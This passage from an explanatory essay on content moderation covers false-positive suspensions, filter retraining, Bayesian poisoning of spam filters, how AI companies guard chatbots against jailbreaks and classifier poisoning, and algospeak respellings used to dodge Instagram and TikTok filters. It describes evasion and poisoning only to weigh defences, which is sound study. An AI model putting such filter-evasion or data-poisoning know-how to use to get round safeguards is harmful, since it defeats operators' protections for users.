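False positives also affect some users more than others. Suppose people write 100 posts a month, and a site suspends anyone its filter flags five times in that month. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of a typical user's posts, independently of one another, the rule suspends about 34 in 10,000 honest users each month. A sex educator whose posts it wrongly flags 10% of the time has a 98% chance of suspension. Counting only violations that a moderator has confirmed would avoid most of these wrongful suspensions,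 although moderators need time and can misjudge posts too.

### How often to retrain

Frequent retraining is useful because a disguise loses its value once the filter has learned it. But each round needs freshly labelled messages, can introduce new mistakes, and gives evaders a chance to influence what the filter learns. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that nobody had tampered with the original training data, which an operator who retrains on live traffic can't safely assume.

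Hayes describes one way this can go wrong, known as Bayesian poison. Spammers paste innocent text into their messages, the filter catches the messages, and it then treats the innocent words as slightly more suspicious. For example, suppose "meeting" appears in 2 of 1,000 spams and 100 of 1,000 good emails, so that 2% of the emails containing it are spam. If spammers paste the word into 150 of the next 1,000 spams, the share rises to 60%, and a filter trained on those messages will start to count "meeting" as evidence of spam, even in ordinary office mail. Every label in this example is correct, so checking the labels won't reveal the problem.

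Another danger is that users may mislabel messages by accident or out of malice, as Lowd and Meek mention. A group of accounts could report a rival's posts as abuse, or mark its own spam as legitimate. An operator can give less weight to reports from new accounts and from people whose earlier reports proved wrong, but this also discounts an honest newcomer's first report.

No single retraining interval suits every filter, so it is more useful to have people read a random sample of passed messages every week and retrain when the share that should have been flagged rises. Before each new version goes live, the operator should run it on a fixed set of harmless messages that is never used for training. If the new version flags noticeably more of them than the old one did, the operator should keep the old one in place while someone finds out why.

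### What language-model companies have adopted

A chatbot can't hide a refusal the way an email service hides a spam folder, because the user is waiting for the reply. A partial alternative is to send some biology questions to a less capable model, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5, so that an honest student still gets an answer.

The after-the-fact check for misuse in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives jailbreakers no immediate feedback, but it can't undo help the model has already given. Both companies also ban accounts and describe some cases in their published misuse reports. Like bans by email and social media companies, these are less effective if a banned user can easily sign up again.

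A language model writes the training examples for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, so outsiders have less opportunity to poison them. But invented examples may miss what real users are doing. Anthropic's rewards for testers partly remedy this by giving people who find a weakness a reason to report it.

### Instagram's restricted hashtags

In 2012 Instagram began restricting hashtags that promoted eating disorders. It blocked searches for some and put a warning in front of others. *Thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) examined 2.5 million posts from the pro-eating-disorder community, from 2011 to 2014, to find out what happened after the restrictions.

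Instagram users respelled the restricted tags, and the spellings became more complex over time. Participation and support for eating disorders were 15% to 30% higher in communities that used the altered tags. Posts with those tags also mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the wider community, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016).

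A follow-up study by some of the same researchers, *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017), suggests how the habit spread. Across more than two million Instagram posts, altered spellings became more frequent and less like the originals. Newcomers drove the change by adopting the most extreme spellings, and those who did so tended to stay active for longer. Spellings that began as a way round a filter had apparently become a sign of commitment to the group.

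Georgia Tech claimed in the headline of its announcement that banning words makes the problem worse, which goes further than the evidence. The study had no comparable Instagram without restrictions to check against, so the community might have grown more extreme anyway. The people who learned the new spellings may already have been the most unwell. The posts also can't show how many teenagers searched for a plain tag, found nothing and gave up, which is the main benefit a restriction could have. The study is good evidence that the community survived the restrictions, but much weaker evidence that the restrictions harmed anyone.

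The researchers suggested leaving the tags searchable and adding links to organisations that can help, or showing recovery-related terms in the search box. This keeps vulnerable people within reach of help, but it also leaves the harmful posts easy to find.

Newer work suggests that hashtags are only a small part of the problem. Blocking a search does not stop a platform from recommending videos that users never searched for. For *Thigh gaps and filtered snaps*, Shrestha, Xie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 professionals and held focus groups with 18 people who had experienced eating disorders. They conclude that manual safeguards place significant responsibility on users, who have to mute, block and report posts themselves. They also cite a study in which TikTok recommended about 44 times as much harmful eating-disorder content to people with eating disorders as to people without them.

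Blocking more words could also silence people who are recovering and use the same tags to ask for support. A harmful post may also contain no blocked words. Shrestha and colleagues give the example of a treadmill video captioned "strong and healthy", with a boast written across the picture about 72 hours on water alone.

### The burden on everyone else

Kendra Calhoun told Yates that people from all backgrounds disguise words on TikTok, but that those who expressed the most fear of suppression were mainly from marginalised groups. Many of the examples in Calhoun and Fawcett's study came from Black, transgender and queer creators. TikTok publishes no statistics that would show whether it removes these creators' posts more often, so this is evidence of fear and the work it creates, more than of biased removals. One queer creator told Klug and Yurechko that TikTok always took down posts reclaiming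 an anti-gay slur, treating them as hate speech, and that they had switched to a pun with an emoji.

Disguised words also make posts harder to find. According to iMEdD Lab's *How journalism tiptoes around algospeak's grocery store*, Erika Marzano of Deutsche Welle had to train journalists to search in algospeak as well as write in it, because otherwise they would miss news on certain topics. Someone looking for advice after an assault has the same problem without that training. A creator quoted in the Press Council of South Africa's *The other side of content moderation* says altered words can also be harder to follow for neurodivergent people and people with learning disabilities.

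At the same time, the disguises make posts harder to avoid, as Dash pointed out. Fanlore, a wiki written by fans, gives no figures but describes TikTok users bringing the problem to Tumblr, where readers block certain tags to avoid posts on distressing subjects.

A platform could reduce both problems by applying the spelling repair and glossaries its filter already uses to recognise "seggs" or "unalive" to the search box and each user's list of blocked words. Someone searching for "suicide prevention" would then find posts that say "unalive", and someone who had blocked "suicide" wouldn't see them. A wrong match would do less harm here than in a moderation filter, because it would add an irrelevant search result or hide one post from one reader rather than lose someone their account.
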